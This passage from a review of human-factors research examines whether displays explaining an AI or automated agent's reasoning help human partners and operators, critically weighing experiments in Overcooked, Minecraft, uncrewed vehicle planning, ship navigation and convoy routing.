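| Status phrase | Better | No significant difference | Faster | Slower (both displays combined) |
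| Full tree | Better | Better | No significant difference | Slower (both displays combined) |

Novices' building time differed between displays (F(2, 22) = 4.67, p < 0.05). They finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05). Experts who also saw the agent's guesses about them were slower than those who saw only how it chose its actions (F(1, 15) = 5.27, p < 0.05). Seeing these guesses made no significant difference to novices.

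Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative agent would do, so the display took up their attention and added little to what they knew. For example, if glancing at the display takes one minute in total over a build, a novice who avoids three needless 40-second trips by using it would finish a minute sooner, but an expert who would have guessed correctly anyway would finish a minute later.

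This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers did not ask the SAGAT questions during the second experiment, because the interruptions could have affected performance. They therefore could not check whether the experts already understood the agent, or whether the novices who built faster were the ones who had learned the most about it.

### How strong is the evidence on novices and experts?

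The researchers divided the participants into novices and experts only after looking at the data. They based the split on solo building times recorded before anyone saw an explanation, so it did not depend on how people responded to the displays. But the groups had only 13 and 17 people, and a handful of unusual builds could have changed the results.

The number of tests is also a problem. The researchers ran at least four, because they examined two factors, the type of display and the amount of policy information, in two groups. The reported statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.02 for the novices' result and 0.04 for each of the experts' results. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would raise these to roughly 0.08 and 0.16 or more, so none would remain significant. The comparison between experts with more and less policy information is especially uncertain because it compares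 different people rather than each person's own builds.

The paper and its supplement also do not report a direct test of whether the displays affected the two groups differently, or an overall effect for all 30 participants. The finding that explanations help novices and hinder experts is therefore a reasonable hypothesis to test in a larger experiment, but it is too uncertain to use as a design rule.

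It also comes from only one kind of partner. The agent gathered materials for a person who did all the building, and the researchers had adjusted its rules in a pilot study to make it cooperative. Experts might gain more from an explanation of an agent that behaves oddly or makes mistakes. The experiment did not include such an agent, so it cannot show whether either display helps people catch an agent's errors.

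### Better opinions of the same agent

Compared with no explanation, seeing the decision tree raised participants' ratings of the agent's intelligence, its qualities as a teammate, the working alliance and how close they felt to it, although it made nobody significantly faster. The status phrase raised only the closeness rating. Paleja and colleagues report that novices and experts gave similar ratings, so the experts seem to have preferred the agent with explanations even though these slowed them down.

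The program was the same each time, so these ratings cannot reflect a better agent. Participants believed they were meeting three different agents, and the one with a neat diagram of its reasoning may simply have looked cleverer. A designer would choose the full tree based on the questionnaires, but would give novices the status phrase and experts no explanation based on the building times.

Not every rating improved. Paleja and colleagues report in their supplement no significant difference in likability, how smoothly the team worked together, or workload. The result for teammate qualities was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). Trust rose significantly only among the 15 people who did not see the agent's guesses about them, although Paleja and colleagues write in the main paper's discussion that all users found the agent with the tree more trustworthy.

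### Reading the rules between rounds

If explanations slow people down only because reading takes time, showing the explanations during a break should solve the problem. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed players the agent's decision tree after each round of a game, somewhat like an after-action review, in which a team discusses its performance after a task.

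The game was Overcooked-AI, a research version of a cooking video game. Two cooks in a small kitchen put ingredients into pots, fetch dishes and serve soup for a joint score. A barrier divided one of the study's two kitchens, so the cooks had to pass items to each other. In the other kitchen they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients, which were easier to make together, earned more points.

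Unlike the Minecraft agent, these agents had learned to play by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for successful behaviour. The researchers assigned ten people to each of five groups:

| Group | Agent | What players could do between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | Decision tree | See the tree and change its questions and actions |
| Retrained tree | Decision tree | See the tree after the agent had retrained on their play |
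| Visible tree | Decision tree, fixed | See the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same fixed decision tree | Take a break |
| Neural network | Neural network, fixed | Take a break |

The groups with the visible and hidden trees played with the same agent, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanation. Seeing the tree did not significantly improve the score in either kitchen, even though players could study it without neglecting their cooking. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed all but a very large benefit. The trees were also tiny, with two outcomes in one kitchen and three in the other, and players may have learned how the agent behaved just by playing with it.

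In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, players who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it (p < 0.05), and their scores improved over the four rounds (p < 0.01). Editing did not have this advantage in the kitchen with the barrier. Players who were familiar with decision trees improved more, so the benefit may depend on skills that many operators lack. Familiarity with video games made no significant difference to performance, which does not support the idea that gaming expertise is what matters, but the study did not repeat the Minecraft study's comparison between novices and experts.

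The unexplained neural network did best overall. Its group outscored every group with a tree in the kitchen with the barrier, and all but the editable-tree group in the other kitchen. The network was also the stronger player in simulations with artificial partners, averaging 403 and 295 points in the two kitchens, compared with 315 and 171 for the tree. An agent that is simple enough to explain may therefore play worse, and in this experiment the explanation alone did not make up for the difference.

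### Showing what the agent believes about its partner

In Minecraft, experts were slower when they could also see the agent's inference about what they were doing. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this kind of information by itself, with a much larger sample. Each of the 279 people in the final analysis played a worker walking to one of four stations. A second character, the fetcher, had to infer which station the worker was heading for and bring the right tool.

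The fetcher was a program that followed a fixed rule. Whenever the worker stepped away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. If only two stations remain plausible, each with a probability of 0.5, a step away from one lowers its probability to 0.025, and rescaling raises the other's to 0.5 ÷ 0.525 = 0.952. This is just above the fetcher's threshold of 0.95, so it commits to the second station. A player who understands the rule can choose a route that reveals the goal early.

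One group could always see on the screen which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could press a button to see them, and a third could not see them. The three groups took almost the same number of steps (p = 0.97) and almost the same time (p = 0.93). With roughly 90 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a moderate benefit. Time spent reading the display probably does not explain the lack of benefit, because the score counted steps, not seconds.

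Perhaps the display gave players little useful information. They already knew where they were going, so they could learn from it only whether the fetcher had worked out their destination, and they could often tell that from its movements.

The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's subtitle that sharing these beliefs "boosts collaboration perception". Satisfaction scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.11). The claim rests on players' written comments, which the researchers analysed with ChatGPT and the first author then checked. In the group without the display, 36% expressed confusion about the fetcher, while 49% of those who always saw its beliefs described deliberately trying to influence it. Of the players who could call up the display, 45% still complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive. The comments suggest that some players used the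 information to form strategies, but not that players generally felt they had a better partner.

### Arrows that did improve teamwork

One visual overlay did raise scores while both partners were acting. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, drew small arrows and icons in an Overcooked kitchen to show the agent's next three actions. For example, arrows right, right and up might mean the agent was taking an onion to the pot in the corner. The overlay did not show the agent's reasons, so in SAT terms it provided level 3 information without level 2.

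The agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they had no explicit plan to display. The researchers therefore trained a separate program on recordings of each agent to predict its actions. In games with people, 60% to 87% of the predictions were correct, depending on the agent and the kitchen.

The 87 participants saw these predictions, random arrows or no arrows, and each played in five kitchens with two agents, one self-centred and one more cooperative. The predictions improved scores significantly in four of the kitchens with both agents. Random arrows did not help, so the benefit came from what the arrows predicted rather than from having something extra on the screen.

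The predictions made no significant difference in the fifth kitchen, where the division of labour was obvious, with one cook filling the pots and the other serving, and the cooks' paths rarely crossed. In the other kitchens, a player who did not know which way the agent would go could easily block it. The overlay seems to have helped when it removed an uncertainty that affected the player's next move, which may be why it helped and the display of the fetcher's beliefs did not.

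Players also gave higher ratings for how well they could predict the agent. The tests of these ratings and the overall tests of the scores treat several games by one person as independent results, the same mistake as in the missile-defence study. The tests of individual kitchens are less affected by this problem and also showed improvements. Wang and colleagues slowed the game to five steps a second to give people more time to respond, and a faster game might leave too little time to use the arrows.

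### Messages in text and speech

Agents can also describe their intentions in words. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) paired 68 people with an agent in a burger kitchen based on Overcooked. The agent combined fixed rules with the language model GPT-4o mini, and in some groups it sent short text messages about its plans. These messages were visual only in that players had to read them; they did not mark anything in the kitchen or lay out the agent's decision rules.

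Each player worked with two versions of the agent. Players' best scores with the two versions averaged 177 and 181 points with no messages, 169 and 170 when only the agent could send them, and 164 and 165 when both sides could. Most players who received messages said they found it hard to pay attention to them and watched the agent's actions instead, but some said the messages saved them from doing a job the agent had already started. The effort of sending messages may also have contributed to the low scores with two-way messaging, since players had to move from the keyboard to the mouse.

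*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) compared text explanations with spoken ones. The Overcooked agent had two learned parts: one chose a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and the other carried it out. One group saw the agent's messages, such as "I'm going to" followed by the subtask, in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and another group heard the same messages from a synthetic voice. To avoid a constant stream of messages, the system gave them only at certain moments, such as when the player was in the agent's way, and at most once every six seconds.

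The 38 participants played four 80-second sessions. The average score was 125 without explanations and 114 with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The text and speech groups did not differ significantly either. The experiment was too small to detect anything but large effects.

The researchers also noticed that scores rose faster in the groups with explanations, though again not significantly (p = 0.09 for the two groups combined). They suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent. The averages point to a less favourable interpretation. A straight line through the four sessions, based on each group's average score and rate of improvement, gives these starting and finishing points:

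| Group | Average score | Gain per session | First session (calculated) | Fourth session (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 125 | 4.6 | 118 | 132 |
| Text | 113 | 8.0 | 101 | 125 |
| Speech | 116 | 11.2 | 99 | 133 |

Players with explanations started about 18 points behind, and by the end those with speech had caught up but not pulled ahead. The explanations may have distracted players until they learned to use or ignore them. The groups may also have differed in skill from the start, which can't be checked because there was no session before the explanations began.

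Several players in the text group did not notice the messages until the later sessions. One wrote that they had been watching the middle of the screen and missed the text below. The experiment therefore tested a display these players hardly saw. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the arrows appeared beside the agent, where players already had to look to avoid a collision.

Speech was harder to miss, but it may have weakened players' bond with the agent. Players who heard the agent rated that bond at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the text group and 4.7 without explanations. The difference between groups remained significant after correction for 13 rating scales. However, the conference abstract by Fernandes and Sardinha reports no significant effects on the same questionnaires, so the finding needs to be replicated.

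The proposed cause is that the agent's actions did not always match its announcements. It chose its subtask again at every step, so it could announce that it was going to the pot and turn away a moment later. A player in the text group noticed this and began to watch the agent's actions instead of its announcements. The Minecraft agent's displayed rules, by contrast, stayed the same throughout each phase of the build, so what a participant learned from them remained useful beyond a single action.

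## Checking an agent's recommended plan in vehicle control and navigation

In the Minecraft and Overcooked experiments, the agent kept working whether or not its partner had read the display. Planning tasks give operators more time, because the agent proposes a plan and waits for the operator to compare it with an alternative and choose. If the explanation shows how the agent reached its proposal, the operator can also look for any step where the agent went wrong.

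The evidence that overlays improve operators' decisions is strongest in tasks of this kind. It is much less clear that they do this by helping operators spot wrong proposals, because decisions also improve when operators accept more of the correct ones.

### Two ranked plans for a team of vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested such a display in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and a scripted agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. They completed three blocks of eight missions, one block at each level of transparency. In three missions of each block, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the agent's recommendation wrong.

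Suppose an agent is recommending a vehicle to watch a harbour gate. It ranks a drone that can arrive in four minutes above a boat that needs nine. The drone is loud, and the commander has told the operator that the people at the gate must not notice the surveillance. If the screen shows only a basic map of the two routes, the operator may assume that the agent has allowed for the noise. If it also gives speed as the reason for the ranking, the operator can tell that the agent has not accounted for the commander's instruction, and can choose the boat. This example is invented, but the agent's errors in the experiment had the same kind of cause.

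The operator in this example already knows the decisive fact, and the explanation shows that the agent has not used it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of displaying reasoning better than the convoy experiments did, where the reason itself gave operators new information about the road. The test is still imperfect because the display also included uncertainty about outside conditions, which is information about the world.

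Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with the level of transparency. Response time did not rise, and neither did workload, whether rated or measured objectively. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which better decisions took more time and effort.

A participant who always took the agent's first choice would have been right in five of the eight missions, so anyone who scored higher must have caught at least one error. But a participant who improved from four to five could have done so by accepting one more correct plan. The agent was also wrong unusually often, in three of the eight missions, which gave participants good reason to keep checking. People may check less when an agent is nearly always right.

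### What a display of uncertainty adds

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, gave participants a similar task, defending a base with a team of uncrewed vehicles and advice from a simulated agent. The basic display was a map showing the vehicles' positions and proposed routes. A second display added the agent's reasoning, and a third added both the reasoning and the uncertainties in the plans.

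| | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Better with more transparency | Better with the two fuller displays |
| Trust | Higher with more transparency | Better matched to the agent's reliability |
| Workload | No increase | No significant increase in ratings |
| Response time | No increase | Longer |

The two experiments therefore produced conflicting results on time. Stowers and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra information participants had to process, and describe it as a small drawback.

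An estimate without a range can make a risky plan look like the best one. Suppose a vehicle must reach a site within 15 minutes, and the agent expects plan A to take 10 minutes and plan B to take 12. Plan A looks better, but because of fog on its route it could take anywhere from 7 to 20 minutes, whereas plan B will take between 11 and 13. An operator who sees these ranges can choose plan B, which will get the vehicle there on time.

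When the interface shows uncertainty, the operator has more numbers to compare and the agent appears less sure of itself. Either could lower a questionnaire score even if the decision improves. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) found that perceived usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance and the use of key parts of the interface increased. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report that adding uncertainty did not raise operators' trust any further. Lower trust would become a problem if operators began to reject plans that usually work.

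Uncertainty about fog or fuel is part of both the situation and the agent's reasoning, so we cannot tell from these experiments which kind of information helped. The experiments also do not separate the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of the reasons displayed alongside it.

The benefit may have come partly from greater acceptance of advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) discusses both teams' work, and its example of what displaying uncertainty can achieve is a higher hit rate, meaning that operators accepted correct advice more often.

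### The Australian vehicle task

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied the same problem in a series of experiments, using a simpler task that they designed in consultation with Australian defence scientists. Most participants were students. On each mission, participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles, and a scripted agent called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles as plan A.

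Each vehicle has scores for travel time, how easily others could discover it, and fuel use. Lower scores are better, and percentages on the screen show how important each score is to the mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as storms, each with a number for its effect. A condition counts only if it lies on a vehicle's path.

Suppose travel time has a weight of 80%, and the other two scores have 10% each. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 28, but a storm on vehicle 1's path adds 14 minutes, for a total of 34. Vehicle 2 is therefore the right choice, but the Recommender does not account for the storm and proposes vehicle 1.

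With the low-transparency display, the operator sees only that the agent gives travel time the most weight. The high-transparency display adds bar graphs of the agent's calculation. The bar for vehicle 1 is at 20 and has no storm symbol above it, and the bar for vehicle 2 is at 28. An operator who compares the graph with the map can see that the agent has missed the storm. In other missions, the agent includes the storm but adds the wrong number, such as 4 instead of 14.

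The map shows all of these facts in every condition, so the graphs add no new information about the world. They show the results of calculations that operators would otherwise do themselves. An operator can use them to check the agent's work or to avoid doing the arithmetic.

The design also makes it easier to confirm right advice than to detect wrong advice. When the agent is right, the graph matches the map. When the agent has missed a storm, the operator has to notice that a symbol is absent. Meanwhile, a green border highlights the bar that the agent wrongly rates as better, and a table beside the graph may also label the wrong vehicle "better". These cues encourage the operator to accept the error.

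### More right advice accepted, but no more errors caught

Three papers from the series report the two kinds of correct decision separately. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested 131 students on 200 missions each. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) covers 193 people, mostly students. It compares the full display with a medium one that showed the agent's final scores but not the calculation.

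| Experiment | How often the agent was right | Acceptance of right advice | Rejection of wrong advice | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | 65% or 90% | Higher (94% against 88%) | No significant change | Shorter (13.5 s against 18.0 s) |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 75% | Higher | No significant change | Shorter |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 80% | Higher (92% against 88%) | No significant change | No significant change |
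| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | 80% | Higher | No significant change | Shorter |

The gain in acceptance is real but small. In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants saw each display on 50 missions, and the agent was right on 40 of them. The increase from 88% to 92% means they accepted between one and two more of the 40 correct recommendations. On average, they rejected wrong advice least often with the full display, although this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

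Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of the group's experiments, including their own two. On average, with higher transparency, participants accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster, perceived less workload and reported more trust. They did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. These findings are fairly robust because the analysis includes the group's unfavorable results as well as its favorable ones.

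The researchers still describe the effect as improved sensitivity, which sounds as if operators became better at spotting errors. The term comes from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of right recommendations that operators accept, and F the share of wrong ones that they accept. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means operators are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative c means they are more inclined to agree.

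Suppose operators with a plain display accept 88% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′) is 1.18 + 0.52 = 1.70, and their bias (c) is −0.33, where a negative value means a tendency to agree. With a fuller display, they accept 92% of right recommendations and still 30% of wrong ones. Their sensitivity rises to 1.93 and their bias towards agreeing grows, with c at −0.44, but they accept the same share of wrong recommendations as before. The pooled results have the same pattern.

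In this task, a needless override and an uncaught error both put the worse vehicle on the mission, so reducing either is equally useful. Which one is reduced matters more in work where following bad advice could kill someone and a needless override causes only a few minutes' delay.

A fuller display can even lead operators to catch fewer errors. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which higher transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and lowered their sensitivity. The results of the series therefore do not guarantee that a fuller display will be harmless, even with similar vehicles and choices.

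### When the agent's reliability changes

Operators may start to reject good advice from an agent they have often seen fail, or stop checking an agent they have seen succeed. Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency would protect against both problems. They assigned each participant an agent that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions, without disclosing the exact figure. Participants had up to 60 seconds to choose a vehicle and also judged whether the agent's information was accurate.

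The rate of correct acceptance was lower for the less reliable agent with the medium display, but did not differ significantly between agents with the full display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency kept people from wrongly dismissing a fallible agent, because they could judge each recommendation by the calculation behind it as well as by the agent's record.

The study's definition of a correct acceptance complicates this conclusion. Participants had to choose the recommended vehicle and also judge correctly whether the information was accurate, so choosing the right vehicle but missing a harmless miscalculation did not count. The lower rate with the medium display may therefore partly reflect mistakes about the agent's arithmetic, which that display did not show, rather than refusals to follow good advice.

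Even with the full display, people relied too much on the more reliable agent. They rejected only 65% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 76% of the less reliable agent's. With the medium display, they rejected almost the same share of the more reliable agent's wrong recommendations (67%). The researchers suggest that people stopped examining the graphs closely once the agent had been reliable for a while.

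This drop from 76% to 65% is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.02 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant in the overall analysis (p = 0.12). The more reliable agent gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and some of those errors did not affect its choice of vehicle. Each person's score therefore depended on only a few decisions.

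Participants trusted the more reliable agent more, rating it 3.14 out of 5 compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one, while the level of transparency made no significant difference to their trust. Workload was slightly lower with the full display, at 53.0 points out of 100 compared with 57.6.

The full display shows more information, but it probably saved time because operators had less to calculate. To verify a final score of 34, an operator with the medium display has to find the relevant storm and redo the sum. With the full display, the operator can compare the agent's +14 with the +14 on the map.

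### When time is short

Checking the graph against the map still takes several seconds. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With only 12 seconds, participants used the agent's advice less accurately and detected fewer of its errors.

The fuller display did not remove this drawback. Transparency improved decisions overall, but mainly because people accepted correct advice more often, and it again made them more inclined to agree with the agent. In another of the group's experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues reported that transparency also did not offset the harm from a second, unassisted task.

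These results suggest a limit to the claim that planning tasks suit visual explanations, because a graph that is easy to read can still take too long to verify. Under a tight deadline, an operator may see the green border but not have time to check for the missing storm.

### Attempts to make people check

If operators accept the display without examining it, designers could try telling them when to look more closely. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft added a label that described the agent as "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice, and told participants that these meant 90% and 60% confidence.

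Displaying uncertainty about the fog casts doubt on one input, and the operator still has to work out whether it could change the choice of vehicle. A confidence label instead estimates whether the final recommendation is right, but it gives the operator no way to find the mistake if the recommendation is wrong.

When the label showed that the agent was only somewhat confident, participants rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice, took longer and reported more workload. Overall, participants who saw the labels did no better than those who did not, and the fuller display did not help them use the labels more effectively.

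The labels could not replace checking. If the agent marked 50 recommendations "somewhat confident", 30 would be right and 20 wrong, so an operator who overrode all of them would fix 20 errors and create 30. To benefit from the label, operators had to examine the graph when they saw it, but participants seem to have used it mainly as a reason to disagree more often.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots saw an aid's confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so doing the opposite usually worked. The value of a confidence display therefore depends heavily on how often the low-confidence advice is wrong.

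In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the same group also tested a warning that told participants with inappropriate trust to take their time and check the display carefully. The warning did not make their decisions more accurate, but higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust.

Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose when to see the full display, hoping that people who asked for the information would study it. Participants chose it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although there was no penalty for doing so. In the first experiment, they tended to choose it for missions they had rated as more difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate than with either fixed display.

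In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues varied the financial stakes of each decision and let participants pay to check the advice with a calculator. Participants checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice when the stakes were high. Higher transparency made them check less and did not make their decisions more accurate.

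Participants who used the calculator less were not necessarily complacent, since they may have used the display to make the same check without it. But if they were still checking as thoroughly, one might expect the display's extra information to make their decisions more accurate. The effect of the stakes is also uncertain. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of incentive in their first experiment, and it changed neither the accuracy of decisions nor how often people asked for the full display.

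### The same graphs without a recommendation

A display that does calculations for the operator could help even if the agent recommended nothing. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). Each student saw no graphs, medium graphs or full graphs, and completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendation was right 82.5% of the time.

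Overall, participants chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. When there was a recommendation, participants who had graphs chose correctly on 91% of missions, significantly more often than those who had none. When there was no recommendation, participants who had graphs chose correctly on 86% of missions, which was not significantly different from those who had none.

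The results suggest that the graphs mainly helped people judge a recommendation. If they had mainly improved people's understanding of the situation, they should have helped in both cases. But the direct test of whether their benefit depended on the recommendation was not significant (p = 0.28), so the experiment could not rule out a similar small benefit in both cases.

The scores show that participants caught many of the agent's errors. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right on 82.5% of missions, but participants were right on 91%. The extra 8.5 percentage points must have come from the 17.5% of missions on which the agent was wrong, so participants caught nearly half of its errors (8.5 ÷ 17.5 = 49%), or more if they also rejected some correct advice. However, the fuller displays have not reliably made operators better at catching mistakes.

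Gegoff and colleagues expected people to examine the graphs more carefully when they had to decide for themselves. Participants judged the accuracy of the information only slightly better without a recommendation (94% against 93%). Any loss of scrutiny caused by the recommendation was therefore small, at least among people who were told to judge the information on every mission.

### Navigators supervising an autonomous ship

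In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 nautical navigators with an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators interpreted the system's information in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. As professionals, they may use a display differently from students who have practised for an hour.

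Four displays differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the researchers chose this content. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information collision avoidance requires, then developed the displays in workshops with five navigators.

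When a ship's navigation system plans a turn to starboard, a display of the decision and planned course shows the navigator where the ship will go. If the display also marks the vessel to be avoided and the rule being applied, the navigator can judge whether the turn makes sense. Adding the input data lets the navigator check whether the system has the other vessel's course and speed right, which can reveal an error in its reasoning. The data can also supply a fact that the navigator had missed.

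Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness and raised workload at every level of transparency. However, with more transparent displays, the navigators understood the system's reasoning (comprehension, the second level of situation awareness) about as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic.

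This is encouraging, because navigators most need to understand the system in complex traffic. But a display that states the system's reasons will help people answer questions about those reasons, as the decision tree did for people who watched the Minecraft agent. The navigators were asked to interpret the system, not to accept or reject its plans, so their better understanding does not show that they would have stopped a dangerous turn or allowed more safe ones.

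The navigators also needed longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care with such displays in time-critical work. Navigators have enough time to read the reasons when two ships are half an hour apart, but may not when a nearby ship suddenly changes course.

### Operators in a nuclear control room

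Process control, the running of plants such as power stations and refineries, is a harder test because the automation has many parts and often acts without asking for approval. In three studies published in 2021, Skraaning and Jamieson had licensed operators work in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count these among the studies with experts that have generally supported transparency, but they also draw warnings from them.

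Transparency is difficult to isolate in a realistic control room. In the vehicle task, researchers can add a graph and leave everything else unchanged, but in a power plant, the state of the automation is also a fact about the plant. If a display shows that a controller has just closed a valve, the operator learns both what the automation is doing and why the flow has fallen. Better performance could come from either piece of knowledge.

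Another difference is that the operators monitor automation and intervene when necessary, whereas the students accepted or rejected one proposal at a time. Operators often do not accept or reject advice at a single moment. This makes it hard to distinguish accepting right advice from rejecting wrong advice, a distinction that is very informative in the vehicle experiments. Researchers would have to record whether operators intervened when the automation failed and left it alone when it was working.

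Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also distinguish between automating a single component and changing the wider system of work. Designers can readily make one component's automation more transparent, but doing so across a whole control room may change the operators' roles, how they divide tasks and how they work together, with unexpected effects on performance. For example, if every operator can see what an automated procedure is doing, each may assume that a colleague is checking it.

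## How seeing the reasoning changes trust and reliance

In the Australian vehicle task, fuller displays led operators to accept more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice. This makes sense if operators often accept a reason without checking it. A reason can affect a decision in two ways, which lead to different mistakes.

An operator may treat an agent's reason as evidence to check against other information. For example, if an agent recommends leaving a road because of a roadblock, an operator who has just heard that the police removed the roadblock can reject the advice. Checking the reason takes time, attention and a source of information other than the agent.

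An operator may instead treat the reason as a sign of competence. An agent that mentions a roadblock seems to have studied the road, so the operator accepts its advice without checking whether the roadblock is still there. This takes almost no effort, but it leaves the operator as easily persuaded by wrong advice as by right advice.

The table shows invented results for 60 recommendations, 40 right and 20 wrong, in a task with two options.

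| | Plain display | Overlay that reassures | Overlay that operators check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| Right advice rejected | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Total accepted | 42 | 50 | 42 |
| Correct decisions | 46 | 46 | 54 |

Operators who are reassured by the overlay agree with the agent more often than operators with the plain display, but they make no more correct decisions, because they accept four more right recommendations and four more wrong ones. Operators who check the overlay agree with the agent no more often than those with the plain display, yet they make eight more correct decisions. The agreement rate alone therefore cannot show whether an overlay helps.

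Operators who check an unreliable agent's reasons should discover its mistakes and trust it less, whereas operators who take the reasons as a sign of competence should trust it more.

### Convoy routes and the age of a report

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes in full the convoy experiments with RoboLeader, which measured both kinds of mistake. Each experiment had 60 participants, with an average age of 21, in three groups of 20. Participants rode in one vehicle of a simulated convoy and supervised a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and a commander told participants by text message whether a hazard was real or had cleared.

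Each participant completed three missions. In each one, RoboLeader, a scripted agent, recommended six route changes, two of which were wrong. To recognise a wrong recommendation, participants had to remember the relevant message from the commander. This was not easy, because a new message arrived about every 30 seconds and some were meant for other units. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the mission.

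The explanations were short texts in a panel beside the map. One group saw only the recommendation, the second also saw a reason for it (such as a possible roadside bomb), and the third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report in hours. The table gives the average results for both experiments.

| What participants knew | RoboLeader's message | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
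|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards on the original route only | Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| | With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| | With reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| Hazards on both routes | Recommendation | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
| | With reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
| | With reasons and ages of reports | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

When participants knew only about the original route, those given no reason accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations, while those given the short reason accepted about a fifth (p = 0.001). Participants in all three groups rejected only about one of the 12 correct recommendations. The short reason therefore made people more selective, as one would expect if they were checking it. The gain in correct decisions was smaller and only borderline significant (p = 0.053).

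The short reason added little information about the road, since an icon on the map already marked the hazard. Wright and colleagues point out that participants in every group had all the information they needed to choose the route without the agent. It is therefore less likely that RoboLeader's reason improved participants' choices simply by giving them an extra fact. The reason probably helped by showing them which hazard the recommendation depended on, and so which of the commander's messages to recall.

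Adding the age of the report undid much of the benefit. Participants who saw the age accepted 2.65 of the 6 wrong recommendations, significantly more than those who saw only the reason (p = 0.016). The researchers suggest that the age was ambiguous. They had told participants what the number meant but not how to use it, and it is hard to tell whether a four-hour-old report of a sniper still matters. Participants who were unsure may have left the decision to the agent.

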